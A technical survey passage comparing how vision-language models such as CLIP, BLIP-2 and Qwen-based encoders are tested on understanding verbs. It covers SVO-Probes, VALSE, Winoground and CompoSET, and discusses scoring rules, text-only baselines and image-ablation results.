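Later studies did not reproduce BLIP's near-50% results from the 2023 evaluation. Vongala, Srivastava and Košecká (2025), in *Compositional Image-Text Matching and Retrieval by Grounding Entities*, measured 84.0% for BLIP overall and 82.5% on verbs. *DisCoCLIP* reports 91.6% overall and 88.6% on verbs. An error in the 2023 evaluation seems the most likely cause of the discrepancy. If the code had merely swapped right and wrong answers, BLIP would have scored far below 50%, so the scores the code used probably carried no information about which photograph was correct. Whatever the cause, the near-50%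 results are poor evidence that BLIP failed to learn verbs.

### Shrinking copies of the dataset

Even under the same scoring rule, results for a single model differ by several percentage points. CLIP's overall score ranges from 81.2% to 85.5%, and its verb score from 77.6% to 82.3%.

CLIP does better on SVO-Probes with a larger image encoder. *ComCLIP* (2022) tested three of CLIP's encoders on three random selections of items. The smallest scored between 82.1% and 82.9%, and the largest between 84.8% and 85.5%. Scores varied more between selections for SLIP, a relative of CLIP, whose smaller version scored between 77.7% and 81.0%.

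Some image links no longer work, so which items each study uses is partly a matter of chance. Vongala and colleagues could use 13,767 of 36,842 items. *DisCoCLIP* had 20,458 of 36,841 items available and then removed those with rare words. Nobody has checked whether the photographs still available are easier or harder than the lost ones.

This matters because the improvements that researchers report are often no larger than these differences. The ComCLIP method, which breaks a picture into parts for the subject, the object and the action, raised CLIP's score by 0.4 to 1.3 points. Vongala and colleagues refined the idea. They use an object detector to find the subject and the object, black out the rest of the picture, and compute a separate vector for each part. They then add these vectors to the vector of the whole image:

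$$I = e_{\text{image}} + s_{\text{subj}}\,e_{\text{subj}} + s_{\text{obj}}\,e_{\text{obj}} + s_{\text{rel}}\,e_{\text{rel}}$$

Each weight $s$ is the cosine similarity between a part of the picture and the matching words, and the "rel" part covers the area that contains both subject and object. The method raised CLIP's score from 84.8% to 86.3% on the same items, but neither score can be compared with one from another paper to within a point or two. The gain was 2.1 points for subjects, 1.5 for objects and 1.0 for verbs, so telling the model where the people and things are apparently helps it less with identifying what they are doing.

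The choice of foils matters more than the choice of model or scoring rule. Vongala and colleagues ran the same version of CLIP on ComVG, a set of subject-verb-object foils built from a different photo collection. CLIP scored 68.5% on verbs, compared with 82.3% on SVO-Probes, but it scored slightly higher on subjects and objects than it had on SVO-Probes.

*DisCoCLIP* reports the one clear exception to the pattern that verbs are hardest. Its model replaces CLIP's text encoder with one that follows the grammar of the sentence, and the best version scored 82.4% on verbs and 80.7% on subjects. But the model was trained on 60% of the paper's SVO-Probes items, so it could have learned regularities of the dataset, and its score isn't comparable with those of models that had never seen it.

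Another version multiplies the word vectors together and so ignores word order, yet it reached 76.5% on verbs, about a point below plain CLIP. SVO-Probes therefore does not test whether a model knows who is doing what to whom. *DisCoCLIP* tested this separately with 95 captions whose subject and object were swapped, such as "A puppy holds a woman". BLIP, which had scored 91.6% on SVO-Probes, preferred the true caption only 36.8% of the time. The sample is small and the reason for the low score is unknown, but a model can evidently do very well on SVO-Probes without reliably telling subject from object.

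### How removing the picture raised the score

The lowest scores come from a 2024 study by Beňová and colleagues, which returned to binary decisions and tested four fusion encoders of the 2021 generation on the true pairs and verb foils of SVO-Probes. They report 46.3% for ViLBERT, which is below random guessing, whereas Hendricks and Nematzadeh had found 60.8% for a close copy of the model.

Most of the difference is in the averaging. ViLBERT labelled 95.4% of the true pairs correctly and 20.9% of the foils. There were 11,571 true pairs and 22,322 foils, and the 2024 study counted every pair equally:

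$$\frac{11{,}571\times 0.954+22{,}322\times 0.209}{33{,}893}\approx 0.463$$

Hendricks and Nematzadeh gave the two kinds of pair equal weight. Under their rule ViLBERT scores

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.954+0.209)\approx 0.582$$

which is close to their own result. Conversely, their 60.8% would shrink to about 50% if every pair counted equally.

A score of 46.3% is also above chance for a model that accepts as many pairs as ViLBERT did. When two thirds of the pairs are foils, a random guesser's score depends on how often it accepts a pair as a match. If it accepts a share $q$ of all pairs at random, it will score about $0.659-0.317q$. ViLBERT accepted 85% of the pairs, and a guesser that did the same would score 39%.

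The 2024 study then repeated the test with the image features set to zero, leaving the models with little information beyond the caption. The reported score rose for three of the four models. The last two columns compare the two ways of averaging; the equal-weight figures are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Picture | True pairs right | Verb foils right | Every pair counts equally | Both kinds weigh the same |
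|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | shown | 95.4 | 20.9 | 46.3 | 58.2 |
| ViLBERT | blanked | 8.3 | 94.7 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| LXMERT | shown | 95.5 | 18.8 | 45.0 | 57.2 |
| LXMERT | blanked | 45.5 | 60.4 | 55.3 | 53.0 |
| UNITER | shown | 94.5 | 22.7 | 47.2 | 58.6 |
| UNITER | blanked | 85.2 | 21.2 | 43.1 | 53.2 |
| VisualBERT | shown | 94.4 | 22.6 | 47.1 | 58.5 |
| VisualBERT | blanked | 40.3 | 67.7 | 58.3 | 54.0 |

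Without a picture, ViLBERT answered "no match" to nearly everything. That answer is usually correct because most pairs are foils, and a model that always gave it would have scored 65.9%. UNITER still accepted most pairs without the picture, so its score fell. When matching pairs and foils are weighted equally, all four models score between four and seven points lower without the picture.

Beňová and colleagues attribute the rise to the imbalance in the dataset, which they treat as a reason to look for a better method than image-text matching. A smaller fix would have been enough for this particular problem. The models did use the picture, since blanking it brought their scores close to chance. Those scores stayed slightly above 50%, perhaps because the models still had the position of each image region, or because some captions appear with more foils than others.

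They also tried removing only the region that showed the subject and every region that overlapped it. ViLBERT became worse at telling true pairs from foils. It now accepted 63.4% of true pairs and 47.0% of foils, and its $d'$ fell from about 0.9 to 0.4. Its equal-weight score stayed at 58.2% because its answers also moved closer to an even split, which offset the loss. The other three models also lost some separation, UNITER the least. The area around the person therefore did contain useful evidence, but that evidence may not have concerned the action, because the overlapping regions would include whatever the person was holding, wearing or sitting on.

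### Six newer models

*It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026) gives the most precise scores so far, from 33,685 items. All six models tested turn the image and the caption into separate vectors. CLIP, BLIP-2, FLAVA and SigLIP2 are established image-text models. The other two are based on the Qwen family of generative models. One is the researchers' adaptation of Qwen2.5-VL, and the other is Qwen3-VL-Embed, which was designed for search. The table gives pairwise ranking accuracy with 95% intervals.

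| Model | Subjects | Verbs | Objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84.0 ± 1.0 | 79.9 ± 0.5 | 87.0 ± 0.8 | 82.0 ± 0.4 |
| SigLIP2 | 85.1 ± 0.9 | 84.6 ± 0.5 | 91.2 ± 0.7 | 86.0 ± 0.4 |
| FLAVA | 87.4 ± 0.9 | 83.8 ± 0.5 | 93.0 ± 0.6 | 86.3 ± 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, adapted | 87.1 ± 0.9 | 85.3 ± 0.5 | 91.8 ± 0.6 | 87.0 ± 0.4 |
| BLIP-2 | 90.0 ± 0.8 | 85.3 ± 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.6 | 87.6 ± 0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embed | 93.5 ± 0.6 | 89.1 ± 0.4 | 93.7 ± 0.6 | 90.8 ± 0.3 |

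All six models score lowest on verbs, although for SigLIP2 the intervals for verbs and subjects overlap. Qwen3-VL-Embed makes about half as many mistakes on verb foils as CLIP, but it still gets 10.9% of them wrong, compared with 6.5% of subject foils and 6.3% of object foils. Its verb score is less than a point above X-VLM's from 2023, but the two studies used different copies of the dataset. None of the six is among the strongest commercial systems of 2026, so the table doesn't show how well those would do.

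The researchers may have lowered some of the scores for CLIP, FLAVA and SigLIP2 by not dividing by the length of the vectors, a step that cosine similarity includes. Without this step, a photograph with a long vector can score higher than its content warrants. This could partly explain why CLIP scores 82.0% here, while Vongala and colleagues measured 84.8% with an image encoder of the same size. The two tests also used different sets of photographs, which could also explain the gap.

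The 2026 study also tested models on yes-or-no decisions, using equal numbers of true pairs and foils. BLIP-2's matching head scored 63.4% and FLAVA's 62.4%, about 24 points below the same models' ranking scores. The matching head is a separate part of each model, so the change in scoring rule is not the only reason for the drop. Qwen2.5-VL, without any adaptation, scored 86.8% when asked whether the image and caption matched. Qwen3-VL-Embed scored 84.2% in a similar yes-or-no set-up. Near-chance performance on yes-or-no decisions is therefore no longer typical of vision-language models, though it persists in some matching heads.

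### From two photographs to thousands

In a real image search, the right photograph has to beat thousands of others, and the most dangerous rivals are the ones that the model itself finds similar. Beňová and colleagues turned SVO-Probes into a search task to find out whether its foils are a good stand-in for such rivals:

1. They drew 100 matching captions and photographs at random. Each caption served as a query for photographs, and each photograph as a query for captions.
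2. Each model searched the whole dataset, with its 13,285 photographs and 10,978 captions, and returned its ten best results per query.
3. Human annotators labelled a result as correct if the caption could fully describe the photograph. Otherwise they recorded whether the subject, the verb or the object was wrong. They didn't know which model had produced the list.
4. The researchers used the wrong results as new foils for the same queries.

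The human labels were necessary because SVO-Probes' own labels are incomplete. If the query is "A girl lies on grass" and the model returns a photograph of a different girl lying on grass, the result counts as a mistake. The first result was correct for 6% to 21% of the queries by the dataset's labels, but for 54% to 90% according to the annotators.

To compare the foils, the researchers held the query $q$ fixed and changed only the set of foils $N$. They then measured the share of foils that scored lower than the correct item $p$ (the best one, if there were several):

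$$a_N(q)=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{c\in N}\mathbf{1}\big[s(q,p)>s(q,c)\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the correct item wins and as 0 otherwise. Averaged over the caption queries, the results were as follows:

| Model | Ten random photographs | SVO-Probes foils | Other models' wrong results | Its own wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.6 | 86.7 | 77.4 | 23.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 98.7 | 90.8 | 82.4 | 33.4 |
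| FLAVA | 98.8 | 90.1 | 79.8 | 25.8 |
| SigLIP2 | 98.3 | 89.5 | 79.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, adapted | 99.1 | 91.1 | 83.6 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embed | 99.3 | 95.1 | 85.4 | 40.4 |

The last column is low because it contains only photographs that the model had already ranked near the top, so the comparison that matters is between the SVO-Probes foils and the wrong results of other models. Across both kinds of query, the correct item beat about 91% of the foils and 82% of the other models' wrong results. The difference was significant for every model in both directions.

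This probably understates how hard real search is. The "other models" column leaves out every photograph that the model under test had placed in its own top ten, so it excludes the foils that were hardest for that model. Even so, ten foils of this kind were as hard as 209 to 431 random items. The gap persisted when the researchers kept only the foils that all three annotators had rejected, although it was then not quite significant for two of the six models. With SugarCrepe, a dataset of altered captions, the order was reversed, and the dataset's own foils were harder.

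One of their examples shows how a foil can be too easy. For the caption "A person walks down a road towards a motorcycle," all six models ranked the correct photograph above the SVO-Probes foil, in which the object differs. But five of them scored another photograph higher than the correct one, even though the annotators had judged it wrong when one of the searches returned it.

Verb errors were the most common type of wrong result for every model, making up 39% to 53% of the total. Object errors made up 24% to 41%, and subject errors 11% to 30%. This fits the ranking scores but isn't independent proof that verbs are harder. Every triplet in SVO-Probes has a counterpart with a different verb, so the dataset contains many photographs that are right except for the action. A search engine whose mistakes were picked at random from close candidates would also return many wrong verbs.

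The labelled lists also revealed biases that the balanced test pairs had hidden. BLIP-2's matching head rejected 77% to 87% of the search results that people had judged correct. The 2021 models had the opposite bias, towards acceptance, and a similarly poor average. Qwen3-VL-Embed was also biased towards acceptance and accepted 41% to 50% of the wrong results. Only the prompted Qwen2.5-VL made both kinds of error at similar rates, accepting about three quarters of the correct results and rejecting more than four fifths of the wrong ones.

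Finally, the researchers checked whether success on the probe predicts success in search for the same query. A model passed the probe if it ranked the correct item above all the SVO-Probes foils for that query, and models passed on 65% to 86% of the queries. Depending on the model and the search direction, the model's first search result was correct for 52% to 91% of the queries it had passed and 53% to 86% of those it had failed. The researchers detected no association between passing the probe and search success for any model.

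The study could easily have missed a moderate link, because it had only 100 queries in each direction and each model failed the probe on just 14 to 35 of them. The labels are also uncertain. Three people labelled the caption lists of four models, with good but far from perfect agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.64 to 0.68, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). A single author labelled everything else. There is also reason to expect a weak link even in a larger study, because the probe depends on how a model scores one particular photograph, whereas a search succeeds if any suitable photograph comes first. A model that gives the original picture of the girl on the grass an unusually low score may fail the probe but still rank a picture of a different girl lying on grass first.

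## One image, two captions: altered verbs and what language alone gives away

SVO-Probes changes the photograph while keeping the caption, but the reverse design shows a model one photograph with two captions. Differences in scenery or clothing therefore can't help the model choose, though language still can, because one caption may be a more ordinary sentence than the other. A text-only baseline shows how often the correct caption can be picked from the wording alone.

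VALSE, the set of foil tests by Parcalabescu and colleagues, has two action tests of this kind. Action replacement tests whether a model recognizes the action in the photograph. The foil changes the verb, so "a man shouts at a woman" becomes "a man smiles at a woman". Actant swap tests whether the model recognizes who does the action to whom. The foil keeps the verb but swaps the participants, so the same caption becomes "a woman shouts at a man".

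### Making a foil that could be true

Both tests use SWiG, a dataset that records who or what fills each role in the actions of the imSitu photographs. For a photograph of shouting, it might list a man as the one who shouts and a woman as the one he shouts at. A program turns the verb and two of the roles into a short sentence. For actant swap, the program only has to exchange the two participants. Replacing the verb takes more care:

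1. The language model BERT proposes other verbs that fit the rest of the sentence.
2. Only verbs that occur in SWiG qualify, and each verb should be about as frequent in foils as in captions. Otherwise some verbs would mark a sentence as a foil.
3. WordNet, a database of relations between words, rules out synonyms and broader or narrower terms, which might also be true of the photograph.
4. Human annotators compare the caption and the foil with the photograph.

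Parcalabescu and colleagues also tried to filter out foils that follow from the true caption, using a natural language inference model, which decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model's "contradiction" labels for action foils were reliable, but up to 97.1% of its "follows" labels were wrong. The filter would have thrown out many good foils, so they dropped it for actions and relied on the annotators.

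Three annotators judged each item without knowing which sentence was the caption. An item stayed in if at least two of them chose the caption and rejected the foil. This left 949 swap items and the 648 replacement items mentioned earlier. All three annotators agreed on 428 of the 648 replacement items, so about a third had a dissenting vote. Some of the models' errors on this test may therefore be defensible.

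### Scores with and without the photograph

The text-only baseline is GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It counts as correct if it gives the true caption a lower perplexity than the foil, meaning it gives the words a higher probability on average. Bugliarello and colleagues compare its scores with those of vision-language models, using pairwise ranking (chance is 50%).

| Model | Action replacement | Actant swap |
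|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no photograph | 66.8 | 76.9 |
| CLIP | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| BLIP, 14 million images | 74.7 | 55.2 |
| ALBEF, 14 million images | 77.6 | 60.5 |
| X-VLM, 16 million images | 79.2 | 64.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 84.4 | 63.2 |
| ClipCap | 75.5 | 87.9 |
| Flamingo | 86.7 | 92.8 |

On action replacement, every model in the table beats GPT-2. The baseline also gives a rough lower limit on how much the image contributes. Suppose BLIP-2 was right on every item that GPT-2 got right, which is 66.8% of them. Its other 17.6 points must then come from the 33.2% of items on which GPT-2 preferred the foil. BLIP-2 therefore chose correctly on at least 53% of the items where GPT-2's word statistics pointed the wrong way. For CLIP the same limit is about 27%. (BLIP's 74.7% is one more reason to doubt its chance-level scores on SVO-Probes, which come from the same study.)

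On actant swap, GPT-2 beats CLIP, BLIP-2 and all the fusion encoders in the table, because foils such as "A ball throws a tennis player" can be rejected without the photograph. If GPT-2 got all such items right and guessed on the rest, its score of 76.9% would mean that about 54% of the test can be solved from language alone. The photograph is needed only for items like the shouting example, where either the man or the woman could be shouting at the other.

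GPT-2 may have had a slight advantage, because Parcalabescu and colleagues also used it to choose among alternative wordings of the true captions. But this can't explain much of its score, because the older GPT-1, which they didn't use to build the test, reached 65.4% on replacement and 72.2% on swaps.

Ranking also hides how small a verb's effect can be. In the original VALSE study, ViLBERT scored the true caption above the foil with the replaced verb in 70.7% of items. Against a foil drawn at random from the whole test, a true caption scored higher only 57.2% of the time. Changing the verb usually moved the score in the right direction, but by less than scores varied from one photograph to the next. The scores were nearly useless as yes-or-no judgements, because ViLBERT accepted 93.2% of the true captions but rejected only 11.9% of the foils.

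### Why caption generators gain the most

ClipCap attaches CLIP's image encoder to GPT-2, which then writes captions. Bugliarello and colleagues scored it by likelihood, meaning the probability it gives to each caption for the photograph. For a caption $C$, a foil $F$ and an image $I$, the comparison splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p(C\mid I)}{p(F\mid I)}=\log\frac{p(C)}{p(F)}+\log\frac{p(I\mid C)}{p(I\mid F)}$$

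The first term on the right compares the two sentences without the image, and it is the only term GPT-2 can estimate. The second compares how well each sentence accounts for the image. A model scored by likelihood is judged on the sum of the two, so when the true caption is also the more ordinary sentence, the model can pass on the first term alone.

In the ideal case, CLIP's training pushes its score towards the second term alone. An ordinary caption appears often in real pairs but equally often in mismatched ones, so being ordinary doesn't raise its score. CLIP therefore benefits less from implausible foils. Training also put little pressure on CLIP to learn who does what to whom, because the mismatched captions rarely had the same words in a different order.

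The scores fit this account. ClipCap and CLIP are almost level on action replacement, but ClipCap is 19 points ahead on actant swap, where the correct caption is easier to pick from language alone. Bugliarello and colleagues also link ClipCap's strong results to tasks where GPT-2 alone beats most vision-language models. ClipCap's 87.9% on actant swap is 11 points above GPT-2's score, which could come from the image or from its language model's extra training on captions.

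Flamingo's 92.8% is just as hard to interpret. Flamingo also generates text, so Bugliarello and colleagues probably scored it by likelihood too, and its language model is far stronger than GPT-2. A fair baseline would be that language model's score on the captions alone, which could be well above 76.9%.

### Removing the foils that language gives away

SugarCrepe deals with this problem by filtering. It has 7,511 items based on MSCOCO photographs, each with a true caption and a fluent foil that adds, replaces or swaps something. According to Beňová and colleagues, its developers removed the foils that a model could detect from text alone. The filter can only catch clues that the filtering models pick up, so a stronger language model might still find others.

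SugarCrepe has no separate score for verbs. The nearest category is relation edits, which mix actions with spatial relations such as "on" and "under". Beňová and colleagues ran it on the same six models that they had tested on SVO-Probes:

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 87.3 | 67.2 | 64.2 |
| SigLIP2 | 90.1 | 77.4 | 69.9 |
| CLIP | 85.0 | 73.8 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, adapted | 87.1 | 74.7 | 72.5 |
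| FLAVA | 90.5 | 77.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embed | 92.1 | 84.9 | 79.2 |

Relations are the hardest category for every model, although the gap from attributes is often within the error of about two points on each score. All six models score lower on relations than on SVO-Probes verbs, and BLIP-2 drops by 21 points. With the image fixed and many language clues removed, the models have fewer ways to get the right answer. But relation edits include more than verbs, so the drop doesn't measure how much the missing clues helped on SVO-Probes.

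### Two photographs and two captions

Another remedy is to give each caption its own photograph and compare all four pairs, as *MASS* did with SVO-Probes. *MASS* used the text, image and group scores from *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). If $s_{ij}$ is the match score of photograph $i$ with caption $j$, and $s_{00}$ and $s_{11}$ belong to the true pairs, the text score (the right caption for each photograph) requires $s_{00}>s_{01}$ and $s_{11}>s_{10}$. The image score (the right photograph for each caption) requires $s_{00}>s_{10}$ and $s_{11}>s_{01}$. The group score requires all four inequalities.

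The names can be confusing because *Why is Winoground Hard?* (Diwan, Berry and colleagues, 2022) uses "text score" and "image score" with their meanings swapped.

Suppose a model gives these scores to the girl on the grass:

| | "A girl lies on grass" | "A girl sits on grass" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of her lying | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Photograph of her sitting | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Each caption scores higher with its own photograph, so the model responds to her posture and passes the image score. But it also has a general bias toward "sits", strong enough that the "sits" caption wins even when she is lying down, so it fails the text score. The model would have passed a test with only the second photograph and failed one with only the first.

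Three quantities describe what is going on in such a table:

$$d=\tfrac14(s_{00}+s_{11}-s_{01}-s_{10})$$
$$b=\tfrac14(s_{00}+s_{10}-s_{01}-s_{11})$$
$$a=\tfrac14(s_{00}+s_{01}-s_{10}-s_{11})$$

Here $d$ measures how far the true pairs outscore the false ones, $b$ is the preference for the first caption regardless of the photograph, and $a$ is the preference for the first photograph regardless of the caption. In the example, $d=0.05$, $b=-0.10$ and $a=0$. The model passes the text score when $d>|b|$, the image score when $d>|a|$, and the group score when $d$ is larger than both $|a|$ and $|b|$.

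A test with only the first photograph requires just $d+b>0$. A model that ignores the photograph has $d=0$, so it passes that test if it scores the true caption higher, but it can never pass the text score.

The chance rates are 1/4 for the text and image scores and 1/6 for the group score. The group rate is higher than 1/16, the product of the other two, because the text and image scores depend on the same four numbers, so a model that passes one is more likely to pass the other.

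A model can also score well below 1/6 without systematically favoring the wrong pairings. With random scores, $a$, $b$ and $d$ are equally likely to have the largest absolute value, and $d$ is positive half the time, which gives 1/6 again. But if a model's scores usually depend more on the particular caption or photograph than on whether the two match, it will fail most items even if $d$ is always positive.

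In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) tested CLIP on prepositions, using photographs of one object on or under another. CLIP chose the right caption for 92.2% of the "on" photographs but only 22.3% of the "under" photographs. The average, 57%, looks slightly better than chance, but the group score for the same items was 3.9% because CLIP nearly always favoured "on".

### Verbs in Winoground

Winoground has 400 items, for which four experts wrote pairs of captions and found photographs to fit. Because the two captions differ only in word order, the test can't replace one verb with another, but it can attach a verb to the wrong person. In one item, the person with the ponytail packs things and the other person buys them, and the second caption swaps "packs" and "buys". Both photographs show both actions, so a model can't match them to their captions by recognising the actions alone.

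Thrush and colleagues sorted 233 items into a group called relation swaps, in which the words that trade places are verbs, adjectives, prepositions or adverbs. The results for this group therefore say something about verbs, but not about verbs alone. Bugliarello and colleagues give them for several models:

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 89.3 | 90.6 | 86.7 |
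| X-VLM, 16 million images | 44.2 | 23.2 | 20.2 |
| BLIP-2 | 38.2 | 17.6 | 14.6 |
| ALBEF, 14 million images | 30.9 | 14.2 | 12.0 |
| CLIP | 22.8 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| ClipCap | 11.2 | 12.0 | 3.4 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

Bugliarello and colleagues list the chance rate for the group score as 12.5%, but the correct rate is 16.7%. BLIP-2 scores between the two, so it is below chance. X-VLM scores 3.5 points above chance, but with 233 items that lead could easily be luck.

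ClipCap's results suggest how much the second photograph matters. On VALSE's actant swap, it beat every model except Flamingo. On Winoground's relation swaps, where it has to choose the right caption for each of two photographs, its text score is less than half the chance rate. A model that prefers the more ordinary sentence regardless of the photograph would produce both results. The items in the two tests also differ in other ways, so the second photograph may not explain the gap.

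Winoground is also hard for reasons unrelated to verbs or word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an earlier analysis in which 19.5% of the items require complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual wording. It also reports that FLAVA's group score is 9.0% when the model compares separate vectors for image and text, but 14.25% when the two can interact before scoring. Interaction seems to help, though both scores are below chance.

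Nikolaus, Salin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Vision-and-Language Transformers Learn Grounded Predicate-Noun Dependencies?*, tested a narrower ability, connecting a predicate, such as a verb, with the right noun. In their controlled test, some models did fairly well and others scored at chance. They concluded that the quality of the training data mattered as well as the amount, and that the best models had also trained on tasks more fine-grained than image-text matching. X-VLM's lead on Winoground is consistent with this, since its training included locating objects in the image.

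### Changing the action within one scene

Tests that use two photographs have the same weakness as SVO-Probes, because the photographs differ in more than the action. Winoground's experts searched for each photograph separately, and only 31 of the items use two photographs from the same series, with the same people and similar backgrounds. On those items, the best group score in Bugliarello and colleagues' comparison was 13.0%, compared with 91.3% for people.

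Delisle and Perona designed CompoSET to remove these extra differences. They generated 80 realistic scenes and had an image model change one thing at a time, which produced 1,776 pairs of images with matching captions. On average, 8% of the pixels change between the two images, compared with about 97% in Winoground. One author checked every candidate pair and discarded 22.4%. Nobody else reviewed the pairs, so there is no measure of how closely two reviewers would agree.

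Three of the 16 kinds of edit concern verbs. Of these edits, 101 change an action, such as reading or pouring, 104 change a pose, such as sitting or standing, and 45 swap the roles of two participants. Some of the poses are those of objects. Each pair has captions of three lengths, and the table pools them. The figures are group scores, so chance is 16.7%.

| Model | Action | Pose | Swapped roles | All 16 kinds of edit |
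|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-2, largest version | 48.8 | 13.5 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| DFN | 33.3 | 12.8 | 1.5 | 10.8 |
| CLIP, large open version | 26.1 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| DreamLIP | 17.5 | 14.1 | 2.2 | 13.7 |
| NegCLIP | 13.2 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| CLIP, small original version | 7.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

All of these models are dual encoders. Delisle and Perona tested 22 of them and found that none beats chance on the benchmark as a whole. But 11 of the 14 models with published results for each kind of edit are above chance on changed actions, and only colour changes are easier on average.

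Changed actions may be easier for models because they involve objects as well as the body. Taking photographs requires a camera, and sweeping requires a broom. The action, pose and role edits also alter between 21% and 31% of the pixels, several times the benchmark's average. Pose edits rarely add an object, and every model scores below chance on them. Changing a girl from lying on the grass to sitting would count as a pose edit here, so the high scores for actions don't show that models could tell those two pictures apart.

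Role swaps are harder still. The small version of CLIP, which scored 68.6% on VALSE's actant swap, gets none of these right. The stricter scoring explains part of the drop, but random scores would still pass one item in six. The result suggests that CLIP's score hardly depends on who is acting on whom, and that the outcome of most items depends on which caption or image it scores higher regardless of the pairing.

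Generative models can do better. On a sample of 200 items covering all kinds of edit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a group score of 42.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0% and 13.0%. The models chose between two options for each question, and the order of the options strongly affected their answers. When Gemini picked the image for a caption, it was right 76.5% of the time if the correct image came first and 30.0% if it came second. Delisle and Perona asked every question in both orders and averaged the results. Stronger models had appeared by late 2026, so these scores don't show the limit for generative models.

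Likelihood scoring was a problem here too. Qwen2-VL, scored by the probability of each caption, chose the right captions for both images in 36.5% of items but the right images for both captions in only 0.5%. Delisle and Perona attribute this to differences in likelihood between images that are unrelated to how well the caption fits. In the terms used above, the preference for one image, $a$, outweighs the match.

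### When hiding the evidence barely changes the answer

A text-only baseline shows what a model could get right with no image, but not which part of an image the model used when it had one. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested which part seven open generative models used, mostly on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. The method would also suit questions about verbs.

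Without an image, all seven models fell to near chance. A benchmark that passes this check appears to require vision. But when the researchers randomly removed three quarters of the pieces a model divides the image into, accuracy on POPE fell by only about three points for two of the models, and for two larger models it didn't fall steadily. The remaining pieces may still carry information about their neighbours, because the image encoder has already mixed information between them. Blacking out parts of the original image, which avoids this problem, led to similar conclusions.

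The researchers then blacked out only the object. The models still answered "yes" in 67% to 94% of cases, compared with 93% to 99% for the intact image. The black shape keeps the object's outline, so some of these answers may be reasonable guesses. When the researchers removed the outline by covering the whole rectangle around the object, the figures fell to between 44% and 84%. In a third test, an image editor replaced the object with an unrelated one, so the right answer was "no". Six models answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time, apparently because the rest of the scene suggested the missing object.

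With verbs, too, removing the image doesn't show whether a model relies on the action or the setting. A kitchen suggests cooking, so a model that relies on the kitchen would fail without the image, just as a model that relies on the cook's hands would. To tell these models apart, a tester would have to hide the person and leave the kitchen visible, much as Beňová and colleagues did when they removed the subjects from SVO-Probes photographs.

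## Predicting a hidden verb with and without the image

A tester can hide the correct verb and ask the model to supply it, instead of asking the model to reject a wrong one. Beňová and colleagues did this in 2024 with the same four fusion encoders that had scored poorly in their matching tests. They call the method guided masking, and they concluded that these models understand verbs better than earlier studies had suggested.

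The method starts from a true caption $C$, such as "A person walking on a trail". Hiding the verb gives $C'$, "A person ___ on a trail". The model receives $C'$ together with the photograph $I$, and its language head, the part that fills in hidden words, assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary:

$$P=f_{\text{lang}}(I,C')$$

The tester reduces the model's five most likely words to their base forms and counts a success if the base form of the original verb is among them. If the original is "walking", "walks" is also correct. In this example, LXMERT's first guess was "walking", with a probability of 66%. Beňová and colleagues allow five guesses because several verbs can fit one picture. For example, "running" is a reasonable answer for a woman jogging. They considered the fifth guess's average probability of 3% still high, but judged later guesses too improbable to count.

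The test used 11,571 true pairs from SVO-Probes and 10,345 captions from V-COCO, a part of MSCOCO that annotators labelled with actions. The table shows how often the hidden verb was among the top five guesses. BERT is the text-only language model that the four encoders started from.

| Model | SVO-Probes: full image | Subject removed | No image | V-COCO: full image | Subject removed | No image |
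|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 73.9 | 71.5 | 62.9 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 72.5 |
| LXMERT | 74.6 | 71.6 | 59.6 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 73.5 |
| UNITER | 74.4 | 72.2 | 62.5 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| VisualBERT | 74.3 | 72.2 | 59.9 | 80.2 | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| BERT | – | – | 36.1 | – | – | 58.5 |

### How much of the score needs the image

The four models keep most of their score without the image, losing 11 to 15 points on SVO-Probes and 5 to 9 points on V-COCO. On SVO-Probes, they beat BERT by about 38 points with the image and by 24 to 27 points without it. The lead that remains without the image probably comes from training on captions, which taught the models what captions usually say. That knowledge is especially useful on SVO-Probes, because Hendricks and Nematzadeh took its word combinations from Conceptual Captions, the models' own training data.

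The nouns in a caption also narrow the choice of verb. A reader can probably fill in "Player ___ a ball with a baseball bat" without seeing the image. The MSCOCO captions used for V-COCO contain more context than the bare sentences of SVO-Probes, which probably explains why BERT does so much better on V-COCO. The image adds less on V-COCO, as one would expect if more of the verbs can be predicted from the text alone.

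Beňová and colleagues contrast the 74% with matching accuracy of about 46%, but the two numbers measure different things. A model guessing from the text alone would do badly at matching, yet it scores not far below 74% here. The effect of removing the image is a better comparison, and it was modest in both tests.

The top-five rule is also too lenient to test the distinctions that verb foils are meant to test. Suppose a model's top five guesses for "A girl ___ on grass" are "sitting", "lying", "standing", "playing" and "walking", in that order. It passes if the photograph shows a girl lying down, even though it ranks "sitting" higher. It would also pass with the same guesses if the photograph showed a girl sitting. So a model can do well at guided masking and still fail to reject verb foils.

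The same leniency can hide what the image contributes, because the score doesn't change if the photograph moves the right verb from fourth place to first. The image looks more important if we use the table to calculate how many missed verbs it corrected. On SVO-Probes, it corrected at least 30% to 37% of the verbs that each model missed without it. But the photograph may have helped by showing an object. For example, a model could guess "riding" from a bicycle on the trail without recognizing what the person is doing.

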